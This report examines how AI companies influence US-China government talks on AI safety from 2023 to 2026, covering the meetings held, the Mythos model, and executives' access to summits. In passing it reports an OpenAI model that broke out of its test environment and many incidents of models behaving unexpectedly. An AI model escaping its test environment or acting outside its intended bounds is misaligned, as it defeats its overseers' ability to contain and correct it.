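# Corporate influence on AI safety talks between the United States and China

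## The official talks on AI between the United States and China

The United States and China have held official talks on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023. In September 2026 they agreed on a standing dialogue and an incident channel, which either government can use to tell the other about a serious AI incident. Private companies build the technology under discussion. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, hold most of the technical knowledge negotiators need. They also lobby their own governments, and any agreement would in practice bind them. The leading American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the best-known Chinese one is DeepSeek.

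Such companies can influence the talks by lobbying and advising their governments at home, or by sending a representative to the talks. It is hard to judge whether they have done so, and whether their influence makes an agreement more or less likely, without knowing what the two governments have discussed and agreed. The record of the talks is short, and the two governments' accounts differ in places.

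### Three kinds of meeting

Diplomats classify such meetings by track. Track one, or official talks, involves government representatives acting for their states. Track two, or unofficial dialogue, involves scholars, former officials, scientists or company staff, none of whom can commit a government. In track 1.5, officials, usually in a private capacity, meet people from outside government.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are an example of track two talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that senior Chinese scientists, among them the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have signed statements there with Western colleagues on "red lines" for AI. A track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023 met for the third time in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with AI among its subjects. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026)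 lists Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks among the participants, and the Asia Society on the American side. Track 1.5 talks are open to business people, although MLex names no company at the August meeting.

Only track one talks can produce state commitments. A company that takes part in the other two tracks may still indirectly influence what officials later say to each other.

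### Who leads on each side

Trade negotiators have run the AI talks since 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side because President Trump put him in charge of the trade negotiations from which the AI talks grew. The Treasury has little experience with AI, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate the other agencies that want to take part. The National Security Council and the State Department, which led the talks in 2024, have a claim to a role, as do the Office of the National Cyber Director and the National Security Agency.

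The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, has most of the US government's knowledge of how to test frontier models. CAISI tests models under voluntary arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. It cannot license a model or stop its release.

He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade with the United States, leads the Chinese side. The Foreign Ministry represents China in international AI talks but cannot direct the agencies that manage AI at home. Those include the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which registers generative AI services; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which deals with industrial policy and technical standards; and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency. China has no direct counterpart to CAISI. The closest is the China AI Safety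 and Development Association, a network of institutes. The association does no testing itself, but several of its members do.

Asia Society calls the result in both countries an "expertise-authority gap", in which decision-makers cannot evaluate the models and the people who understand them lack the authority to decide. The gap makes the U.S. government depend on the developers, since CAISI can see an unreleased model only if the company agrees.

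### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

President Biden and President Xi Jinping began discussing AI in November 2023 at a meeting in Woodside, a town south of San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI, and that the leaders had authorised a diplomatic effort to begin the following year. Both sides agree that the meeting produced a mandate to talk. China later described its aim in the talks as carrying out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco.

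The first intergovernmental meeting followed in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of AI, including that it could escape human control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated this worry as academic and soon turned to export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally assumes any American proposal to restrict a capability is a trap.

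The witnesses whom the newspaper names are American, but the Chinese government's own account supports theirs on the main point. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two governments' readouts (the summaries published after a meeting). China reported that it had objected strongly to US restrictions on its AI sector. The United States reported that it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China also wanted the United Nations at the centre of global rules for AI, which Washington did not endorse. Both governments called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and announced no common project.

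Accounts differ on why the meeting went this way, which matters for deciding who should attend such talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society instead describes the American team as generalist diplomats and White House staff without technical capacity or authority over frontier models. Geopolitechs records that the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT joined the Chinese delegation, so it was not purely political either, although the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led it. The two sides therefore probably differed more in purpose than in expertise.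 Beijing gave the lead to the department that manages relations with the United States, which treated AI as part of those relations.

Six months later, in November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times overstates this as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes early warning and communications. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that there was no formal agreement. Each government already favoured the restraint for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and where to announce it. Even so, Asia Society wrote in mid-2026 that Lima remained the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

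### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found little interest. The two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for two years after Geneva. They returned to the subject in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. The statement, carried in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no scope, date or participants. The White House made no matching announcement at the time, so the American understanding of the agreement has to be drawn from interviews, which are not quite consistent. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries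 would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump, asked about guardrails on Fox News, said that they were hard to arrange between competitors, then said that he wanted some. Geopolitechs reproduces both interviews.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks took about eighteen weeks to begin. In July, Quartz (2026), citing a Reuters report, wrote that Bessent would lead the American delegation in September but that the participants and agenda were not yet settled.

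He Lifeng, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met in New York on Sunday 20 September for a trade consultation. Xinhua's report, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI only in the headline and in one sentence at the end, where it reports that the teams discussed the subject. Berkowitz (2026) gives slightly more detail in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reporting that Bessent used that weekend's meetings with Chinese officials to work on the incident channel. The September talks were the two countries' first AI dialogue under Trump, more than two years after the one in Geneva, although Fortune's summary of Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls them the first between the two countries.

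The Washington summit later that week yielded the most definite result so far, and each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side. Both texts have a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. They differ in three details:

- The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, and wrote that the leaders had agreed to use this term. The Chinese text has "AI" throughout, including in the name of the dialogue.
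- In the American text the two countries have "established" the dialogue. In the Chinese text they have agreed on its establishment.
- The next exchange was to take place "by" November according to Washington, and "in" November according to Beijing.

The last two are small, and translation may explain them. The first is harder to explain that way, because the White House announced an agreement on vocabulary that the Chinese government did not follow in its own English text a day later. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough for the channel or what one side would have to tell the other. Xi pressed for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

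### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the next summit would advance the new dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. On 16 November the United States tightened its chip restrictions again. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC).

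BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) presents the meeting as an agreement on safety rules. The phrase comes from an NBC interview in which Trump said the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not got into what "minimum" meant. On 20 November he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would do "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what these would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

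The Chinese statements are even vaguer. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Foreign Ministry reported that Xi had called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The ministry described no specific mechanism. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi's remark in nearly the same words. It seems that both presidents spoke in favour of some limits and that Trump afterwards described this as an agreement. The Shenzhen meeting produced no identifiable guardrail. On the same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which does not rule out a bilateral deal but gives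 little reason to think he had just made one.

A second claim from Shenzhen would go well beyond Lima. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, adds that the Chinese Foreign Ministry spoke only of human control in general and did not mention limits on military systems. For now, the only evidence for the agreement is the word of Bessent, the American official who leads the talks.

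The incident channel also seems to have made little progress. In September both governments agreed to establish it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the position in November as an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying incidents, with its scope and operation still unclear. The newspaper may have chosen its words loosely, or the governments may have promised more in September than their officials had worked out. The reports from Shenzhen do not describe a separate session of officials under the dialogue's name, so it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place outside the presidents' hour together.

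At the beginning of December, Trump and Xi still had a fourth meeting of the year ahead of them. They plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), which reports on a new dispute over Chinese regulations and American companies. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, so AI will have to compete with trade for attention at the summit.

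### Where the companies were

Reporters and governments have named few attendees of the meetings besides the leading officials. The table lists those named for each meeting, along with any company executives known to have attended the wider event.

| Meeting | United States | China | Company executives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Biden | Xi and his foreign minister | No record | Los Angeles Times |
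| Geneva, May 2024 | Chhabra (White House), Center (State Department) | Foreign Ministry, with the science ministry, NDRC, CAC and MIIT | No record | MacCarthy and Schonander; Geopolitechs |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden | Xi | No record | Geopolitechs |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump | Xi | Jensen Huang of Nvidia; others announced for the trip | The Straits Times |
| New York, September 2026 | Bessent, Greer | He Lifeng | No record | China Daily |
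| Washington, September 2026 | Trump | Xi | Jensen Huang of Nvidia | The Straits Times |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump | Xi | No record | The Straits Times |

Before the Beijing trip, analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai cited press reports that the business leaders accompanying Trump would include Tim Cook of Apple, Elon Musk and executives from Qualcomm, Blackstone, Citigroup and Visa. Of these, only Musk runs a frontier AI developer, xAI. The analysts thought it notable that the list omitted Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips at the centre of the export dispute. Reuters later reported that he was at both the Beijing and Washington summits, so the advance list is not a reliable record of who attended.

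An executive can attend a summit without taking part in its AI talks. No account shows that a company representative sat in on the AI discussion at any of the seven meetings, or that either government consulted a company beforehand about its negotiating position. This is weak evidence that neither happened, because the accounts rarely mention anyone below the heads of delegation. In May 2026 Bessent praised Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as "very good partners" of the US government, but he was speaking of voluntary cooperation at home and did not say that they had helped to prepare the talks. There is even less evidence about Chinese AI companies, since the accounts neither place them at the meetings nor rule them out.

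Asia Society argues that any agreement will need a mechanism for the developers and the testing bodies to contribute, because small teams inside the companies hold the expertise. Neither government has described such a mechanism, if one exists.

### Five measures of success

What would count as success depends partly on what one wants from the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange between technical experts, without bargaining, and think that even shared norms are too much to aim for at this stage. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whose view they reject, wants agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University offered The Straits Times a test that either camp could accept, namely whether what the leaders agree turns into working arrangements that no longer need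 a president to settle every dispute. Five measures make these different hopes observable from outside:

1. Meetings continue. Officials meet again when they said they would, and the series survives a quarrel or a change of president. The series that began in Geneva failed this test. Four presidential meetings in a year would be a good sign, but a session of officials with technical staff would be a better one.

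2. The two governments define terms jointly. This means the same definition in both texts, above all of an "incident". So far they have not settled on a common name for the technology.

3. They use the channel. A real notification would be the clearest evidence, though governments may keep it secret, and a quiet line may only mean that nothing has gone wrong. A published test or joint exercise would also count.

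4. They make commitments. Both governments state, in writing, something that they will do or refrain from doing. By this standard the Lima declaration passes in a modest way. The "minimum guardrails" and the military understanding from Shenzhen do not yet.

5. They keep them. This is the hardest to observe, since it takes some means of checking, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. It also takes some care to interpret. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right about Lima, both countries would have kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons anyway, and their doing so tells us little about whether the talks changed anything.

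## How companies gain or lose influence over the talks

A company has influence over the talks if something it does changes whether the governments meet, what they discuss or what they agree on. It can have this influence without attending. No account reports a company representative being present while the two governments discussed AI, yet Anthropic, which has quarrelled with parts of the US government, probably did more than any other company to restart the talks in 2026. Access, meaning the chance to speak to a leader or a negotiator, may lead to influence, but several companies had a good deal of access in 2026 with no visible effect on AI safety.

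### Five forms of influence

The most obvious way for a company to influence the talks is to take part in them. Its representative can join the delegation, or attend part of a session as an expert, and speak while the officials negotiate.

Technical advice is harder to see from outside because the officials do the talking. Company staff brief the delegation beforehand or are available during the session to answer questions. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recommends this for the American side. He wants the two countries to compare ways of testing models, for instance how to organise a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. But he thinks they should not tell each other how they get models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialised biological knowledge that goes into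 some models. Officials need someone to explain which information is safe to share, and the developers know best. This gives company advisers some influence over what a delegation shares, which they could use to protect a trade secret or avoid an unflattering comparison. Singer tells officials to bear the companies' own interests in mind.

Companies lobby on the agenda to influence what a government seeks from the talks. An adviser explains how a test works, while a lobbyist argues that the government should offer to share it or should discuss something else. One person can do both in the same meeting, so the two roles can be hard to tell apart in practice. Before the September summit, the AI industry pleaded with Trump to negotiate a framework on AI with Xi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump’s summitry* (2026). Nvidia's lobbying over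 chip sales is another example.

A company can influence the talks without any contact with them, because it knows things about its models that governments do not and can often decide what to disclose and when. The executive order on frontier models that Trump signed in June 2026 still lets developers decide whether the government sees a model before release.

Asia Society describes one field in which the US government depends less on companies because it has knowledge of its own. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories to test Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. Anthropic still has to supply the model, but the government knows more about the weapons. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may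 be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange with China, because neither country wants such capabilities to reach third parties. American officials could also discuss nuclear risks using results from tests they ran themselves, which may help.

A company can also force an issue onto the agenda by releasing a powerful model, withholding one, or disclosing that one has caused harm. It can do this without having the talks in mind or asking any official for anything, but it cannot control how governments respond.

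### Exclusion and refusal

Exclusion means keeping out a company that is able and willing to contribute to the talks. Its own government can do this by leaving it out of a delegation or ignoring its advice. The other government can do it by objecting to its participation, or by making any dealings with it illegal or embarrassing. This can happen even when no one has the talks in mind. In 2025, the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute in China's AI safety network, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Asia Society thinks this would make the academy's participation in the dialogue awkward, and a company on the list would have the same problem.

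A company may also choose to stay away. How to bring it into the talks depends on why it is absent. If its own government left it out, an invitation is enough. If the other government objects, the two governments have to resolve the objection. If the company itself refuses, it needs a reason to change its mind, such as an assurance that nobody will use its answers against it.

Different reasons for a company's absence from the talks look the same from outside, because reporters see only that the company was absent. A company may also decide to stay away because of a telephone call that nobody reports. A company that is absent still has its information and can still act in ways that governments have to respond to.

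### Mythos and the return of the talks

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and kept it from general release. Officials and people in the industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon. The best evidence that it changed the talks comes from officials' statements at the time. In May, officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. On the Sunday before the Beijing summit, a senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted to use the leaders' meeting to start discussing such a channel, though its form was undecided. Jake Sullivan, who had found the incoming Trump team uninterested in the dialogue, said that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

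There is some evidence of alarm on the Chinese side too. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, told the newspaper that the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". However, these technologists do not speak for their government, and they may despair at falling behind without fearing an accident.

Other things besides Mythos had changed since Geneva. Singer points out that China had begun to invest more in AI safety. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the results as similar to his company's. The visit to Beijing also gave both governments an occasion to announce something. But opinion in Washington had not changed completely. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank,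 told the Los Angeles Times that there was still almost no support among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on AI governance.

Mythos is probably the best explanation for why the talks resumed when they did, but they might have resumed without it. Singer credits both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with finding security flaws that experts had missed for decades. In a CNBC interview that Geopolitechs reproduces, Bessent said he expected OpenAI's next release and then Google's to make a similar jump within months. Another company's model might have caused the same alarm by the autumn.

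Anthropic had little say in what came next. Bessent spoke of best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, a narrower concern than the loss of control over AI that the Americans had brought to Geneva. Anthropic, whose model had alarmed two governments, was also among the first to face consequences at home, where the Commerce Department put export controls on its most advanced models. Asia Society reports that one order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a later model, because foreign adversaries might "jailbreak" it (bypass its safeguards).

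### Anthropic's standing in Washington

Departments of the US government have treated Anthropic quite differently, and only some of them matter to the talks.

Anthropic's worst relations are with the Pentagon. Their negotiations over how the military could use the company's models broke down when the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms as an infringement on the military's authority. The Pentagon then blacklisted Anthropic as a threat to the US supply chain, and the company sued. The case was still open in mid-September, according to *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

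The White House has also been hostile at times. In April it forced out Collin Burns as head of CAISI four days after he started, because he had once worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Asia Society considers CAISI indispensable to any serious discussion with China about models, so its head is an obvious source of technical advice for the delegation. Burns would have advised the delegation as an official, not on Anthropic's behalf. His removal suggests that past work at a company this White House disfavors can count against the people best able to explain frontier models to negotiators.

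A month later Bessent praised the three large developers as partners and named Anthropic first. His opinion matters more here than the Pentagon's because he leads the talks, but officials can consider a company a good partner at home without asking for its views on China.

Anthropic repaired its relationship with the Commerce Department by negotiating. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, led the talks that got the export controls lifted. In early September he appeared beside Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a G20 technology summit and praised Trump's support for data centres. Lutnick said that the company had "gotten religion". The Pentagon made it known that its own blacklisting of Anthropic was still in effect.

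This truce came under strain on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and slower development. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. Even so, three days later Brown discussed AI safety risks by video link with Lutnick and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

That conversation is the closest thing on record to a company advising senior officials on safety shortly before a round of talks. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, and Bessent was to meet He Lifeng in New York five days later. However, there is no evidence that Brown's comments reached Bessent. People familiar with the matter said Lutnick was keen to counter negative messages about AI before the November midterm elections, which would not have made him eager to pass the comments on.

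### Executives in Beijing and at the White House

Trump took seventeen executives to Beijing in May. The Associated Press report *Who was on Trump's plane to China?* (Chapman, 2026) lists executives from banks, card companies, Boeing and the grain trader Cargill, among others. In September the White House invited a larger group to the state dinner for Xi, and The Straits Times' *Full guest list for Trump's state dinner with Xi* names them. The table shows who came from the leading American AI and chip companies.

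| Company | Beijing, May 2026 | State dinner, 24 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Jensen Huang |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Elon Musk |
| Meta | Dina Powell McCormick | Mark Zuckerberg |
| OpenAI | – | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman |
| Google | – | Sundar Pichai, Sergey Brin |
| Microsoft | – | Satya Nadella |
| Anthropic | – | – |
| AMD | – | Lisa Su |
| Qualcomm | Cristiano Amon | Cristiano Amon |
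| Micron | Sanjay Mehrotra | Sanjay Mehrotra |

None of the three developers that Bessent praised as partners that month had anyone on the Beijing trip. The delegation's makeup suggests a trade mission in which AI companies took part mainly as sellers of chips. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, places Altman on the trip, but he is not among the seventeen people Chapman lists.

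The account of what the executives did there comes mainly from one commentator, Chen, in *Behind the Scenes*. Chen writes that they stood behind Trump and his cabinet in the Great Hall of the People on 14 May, and that each had a minute or two for an introduction. Chen says this took nearly half an hour from the time meant for negotiation, which is plausible for seventeen people. Chen adds that none of them could raise their company's specific problems in that time, and that many would not have wanted to in front of the others. After Trump left, executives from Citi and Visa stayed in Beijing for private meetings. If Chen is right, the companies' presence took some negotiating time from the two governments and gave the companies very little, although it is unknown whether the presidents would have spent that half hour on AI.

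According to Stan, the two sides discussed shared safety standards at the May meetings but signed nothing. Even on chips, where Huang had most at stake, his presence seems to have achieved little. Greer said at the time that export controls were "not a major topic", and in September Chinese customs were still blocking the chips that Washington had licensed. Fudan University reports that some observers saw Huang's late addition to the trip as a signal from Washington to Beijing. If they are right, the US government was using Huang to influence China, and his place on the trip is little evidence of his own influence.

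The Wire China's *The Chinese Companies That Made the Trump-Xi Dinner Cut* (2026) reports that the Chinese hosts left some of the country's most prominent business leaders out of the May banquet and avoided its most competitive companies in AI, chips and electric cars. Lenovo and Haier, which have sold computers and home appliances in America for years, attended. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also attended. It develops AI models and had a long dispute with Washington, and The Wire China calls it arguably the most controversial of the Chinese guests.

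The September dinner offered companies better access, at least in principle. The guests included Bessent, Greer, He Lifeng and Zheng Shanjie, who heads the NDRC, so the people in charge of the AI talks were in the same room as the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Cook, Huang, Musk and Su sat with the two presidents. Of these four, only Musk runs a frontier AI developer, while the others run hardware companies.

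The Irish Times' *Trump-Xi dinner guests included Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and more* (2026) describes a speech in which Trump went off script to invite everyone to see the construction site of his new ballroom. He did not mention AI. The newspaper adds that if any guests reached an understanding about the technology during the visit, they have not told the public.

The order of events also suggests that the dinner did not shape the talks. Bessent had worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before, and Trump's team had announced both the dialogue and the channel before the summit, as Prescott notes in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026). The presidents' meeting added no details. The dinner cannot have produced what the governments had already announced, and nothing that followed can be traced to it. A private conversation between an executive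 and Bessent or He may have had some effect later, but there is no sign of that so far.

Anthropic was not on the list, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Heres who is attending the Trump-Xi state dinner*, a repost of a CNBC report. The White House drew up the list, so the most likely explanation is that it was punishing Anthropic for Amodei's essay, which had angered Trump twelve days earlier, or for the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. Neither the White House nor Anthropic has confirmed this. Anthropic could also have declined an invitation, since CNBC describes the list as one of people who would attend. Anthropic did not lose much influence over the talks by being absent, because the companies that were there do not appear to have gained any.

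### The charge of ceremony

Prescott's commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is the sharpest criticism of the companies' role in the summit. He argues that Trump, Xi and the AI industry collectively chose ceremony over action, and that people will remember the summit as a fatal blunder if a more harmful incident comes before any serious restraint. He contrasts the dinner with the companies' disclosures that week. OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment, and Axios reported that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models behaved unexpectedly. Prescott asks why the national leaders could not act if the companies themselves were raising the alarm.

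The charge against Trump is well supported. Two days before the dinner, he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage AI and "not rein it in". After the meeting, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Xi had at least publicly called for human control of AI, though he didn't propose a way to achieve it.

The case against the companies is weaker, because it rests largely on their attendance at the dinner. They had asked for AI to be on the presidents' agenda but had no power to put it there. The Los Angeles Times writes that the industry's pleas, along with calls from both parties, "fell on deaf ears". Stan reports that Beijing had also rejected the industry's proposal to slow down, calling it fearmongering. An executive who skipped the dinner in protest would have risked the kind of treatment Anthropic had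 been getting from parts of the administration.

Prescott's view still has some support, because the companies did not make one clear request. Altman had quickly embraced Amodei's essay, but three days later, at a technology conference in San Francisco, he and Huang both argued that companies would develop the technology at a safe pace without regulation. OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the same day that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The developers were therefore able to coordinate, but it is unclear whether they had agreed on anything they wanted from Beijing, and a president who disliked the whole subject could easily ignore them.

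Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University takes a calmer view of the same summit in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?*. He also sees little progress on AI but is not surprised, because neither government wants to slow development and China suspects the United States of using talk of safety to keep it in second place. He doubts that the incident channel will be very useful, because China has difficulty communicating in a crisis. For now, he expects the dialogue at best to help each country understand the other's position.

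Prescott and Bresnick disagree about whether the two countries could have reached any understanding. Prescott believes they could have, even if it only meant both taking similar steps in parallel. If Bresnick is right that they could not, a sober working summit would have achieved about as much as the dinner did. The meeting in Shenzhen two months later fits Bresnick's view somewhat better, since it produced no guardrail either, even though no AI executive is reported to have attended.

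### Chinese companies and their government

In July 2026 a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the first such trip in seven years. The members met officials, diplomats, think tank experts and business representatives, but could not get many of the meetings they wanted, including some with leading technology companies. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called the missed meetings "itself a data point", as Razdan reports in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (2026).

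This case is harder to interpret. The companies appear to have refused, but the analysts in Razdan's article attribute the decision to Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy, which would mean that the companies' own government excluded them. The companies also had their own reasons to refuse. The commission writes an annual report on China's military, economic and technological development, and anything they told it might have been used to argue for new restrictions. At the time of the visit, the United States was also accusing Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of improperly using Anthropic's models. Caution could therefore have led either the companies or Chinese officials to decide against taking part.

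The refusal did not directly affect the official talks, because the commission has no part in them, but it left Congress with less first-hand knowledge of the companies that an agreement would have to bind. Contact with Chinese companies also appears to have been limited around Xi's visit to Washington in September. Before the visit, a person briefed on the preparations told CNBC that they knew of no Chinese companies invited to join him. No Chinese developer attended the dinner, and the guest with the closest link to one was Jeff Yass, an American investor in ByteDance.

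A common explanation, supported by considerable evidence, is that Chinese companies simply follow government orders. The Cyberspace Administration requires developers of large language models to pass security assessments, and its registration system is the main clearance for generative AI services. The NDRC has become involved when AI companies restructure overseas, which gives it influence over their foreign ties. Military science groups in cities such as Shenzhen watch for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. A May report in the Los Angeles Times describes Chinese companies as following a state-sanctioned strategy of building AI into particular industries, in contrast to the American race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a model that can do any intellectual task a human can.

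Chinese companies may concentrate on applications because the state wants them to, or because they cannot afford anything else, so this focus is limited evidence of state influence. Remler doubts that China has fallen behind by design, and notes that the leaders of its top AI laboratories complain openly about their lack of computing power. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, put OpenAI's value in May at close to $800 billion and that of leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. A company with little money and few chips would probably choose the same applications without the state's recommendation. A case in which the state and a company wanted different things would be better evidence.

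Asia Society describes a case of companies reportedly resisting the Chinese government. The National Data Administration, founded in 2023 under the NDRC, is supposed to build a national data market and break up the private stores of data that large technology companies control. To do this, it needs to know what data they have, but early attempts to take an inventory have reportedly met resistance because the data is commercially valuable. This is a single example from a secondary account, and it concerns data rather than safety. But it suggests that companies do not always do as they are told, even on something that planners regard as central to China's AI ambitions.

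It is also often unclear whose orders a company would follow. Asia Society describes a system in which the Cyberspace Administration, the NDRC, the industry ministry and the security services pursue overlapping aims and check one another. A company whose supervisors disagree has some room to choose among them. Not everything a company does has state backing, either. In April, the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, but it did not claim in its memo that Beijing had endorsed this.

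The US government also gives companies orders. Within a few months it had blacklisted Anthropic, restricted who could use the company's models and removed an official who had once worked there. The two countries differ more in how a company can respond. Anthropic responded publicly by suing one department, bargaining with another and publishing an essay that the president hated. The resistance that Asia Society reports in China is quiet and seems to consist mostly of not handing things over.

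Chinese companies probably have the least freedom in their contacts with foreigners, and therefore little chance of joining the talks unless Beijing wants them there. Their technical knowledge may still reach diplomats through scholars. The Foreign Ministry lacks technical staff and relies on outside experts, especially at Tsinghua University. One of them is Xue Lan, who also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. His institute belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has good relations with the leading developers.

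Chinese companies' strongest influence may be their control of information. Asia Society finds that government testers in China do not work as closely with developers as CAISI does with American ones. A state that can stop a model's release may still know little about what the model can do. Chinese officials might therefore be able to promise more on behalf of their companies than American officials could, but be less able to tell whether existing models already broke the promise.

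## Companies in the unofficial dialogues

Some of the Tsinghua scholars who advise Chinese diplomats also meet Americans in unofficial dialogues. A company can send staff to these meetings without needing a place on a government delegation. OpenAI and Anthropic sent staff in 2023, before the two governments had held any official talks on the dangers of AI. How much influence this gives a company depends on whether officials use what the dialogues produce and how freely its staff can speak.

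### How an unofficial dialogue works

An unofficial dialogue usually begins when two institutions, one in each country, agree on a subject and each assemble a team. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a dialogue on AI and national security this way in October 2019. An outside mediator can also convene the participants. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that the Shaikh Group, a mediation body, led the meetings that OpenAI and Anthropic attended.

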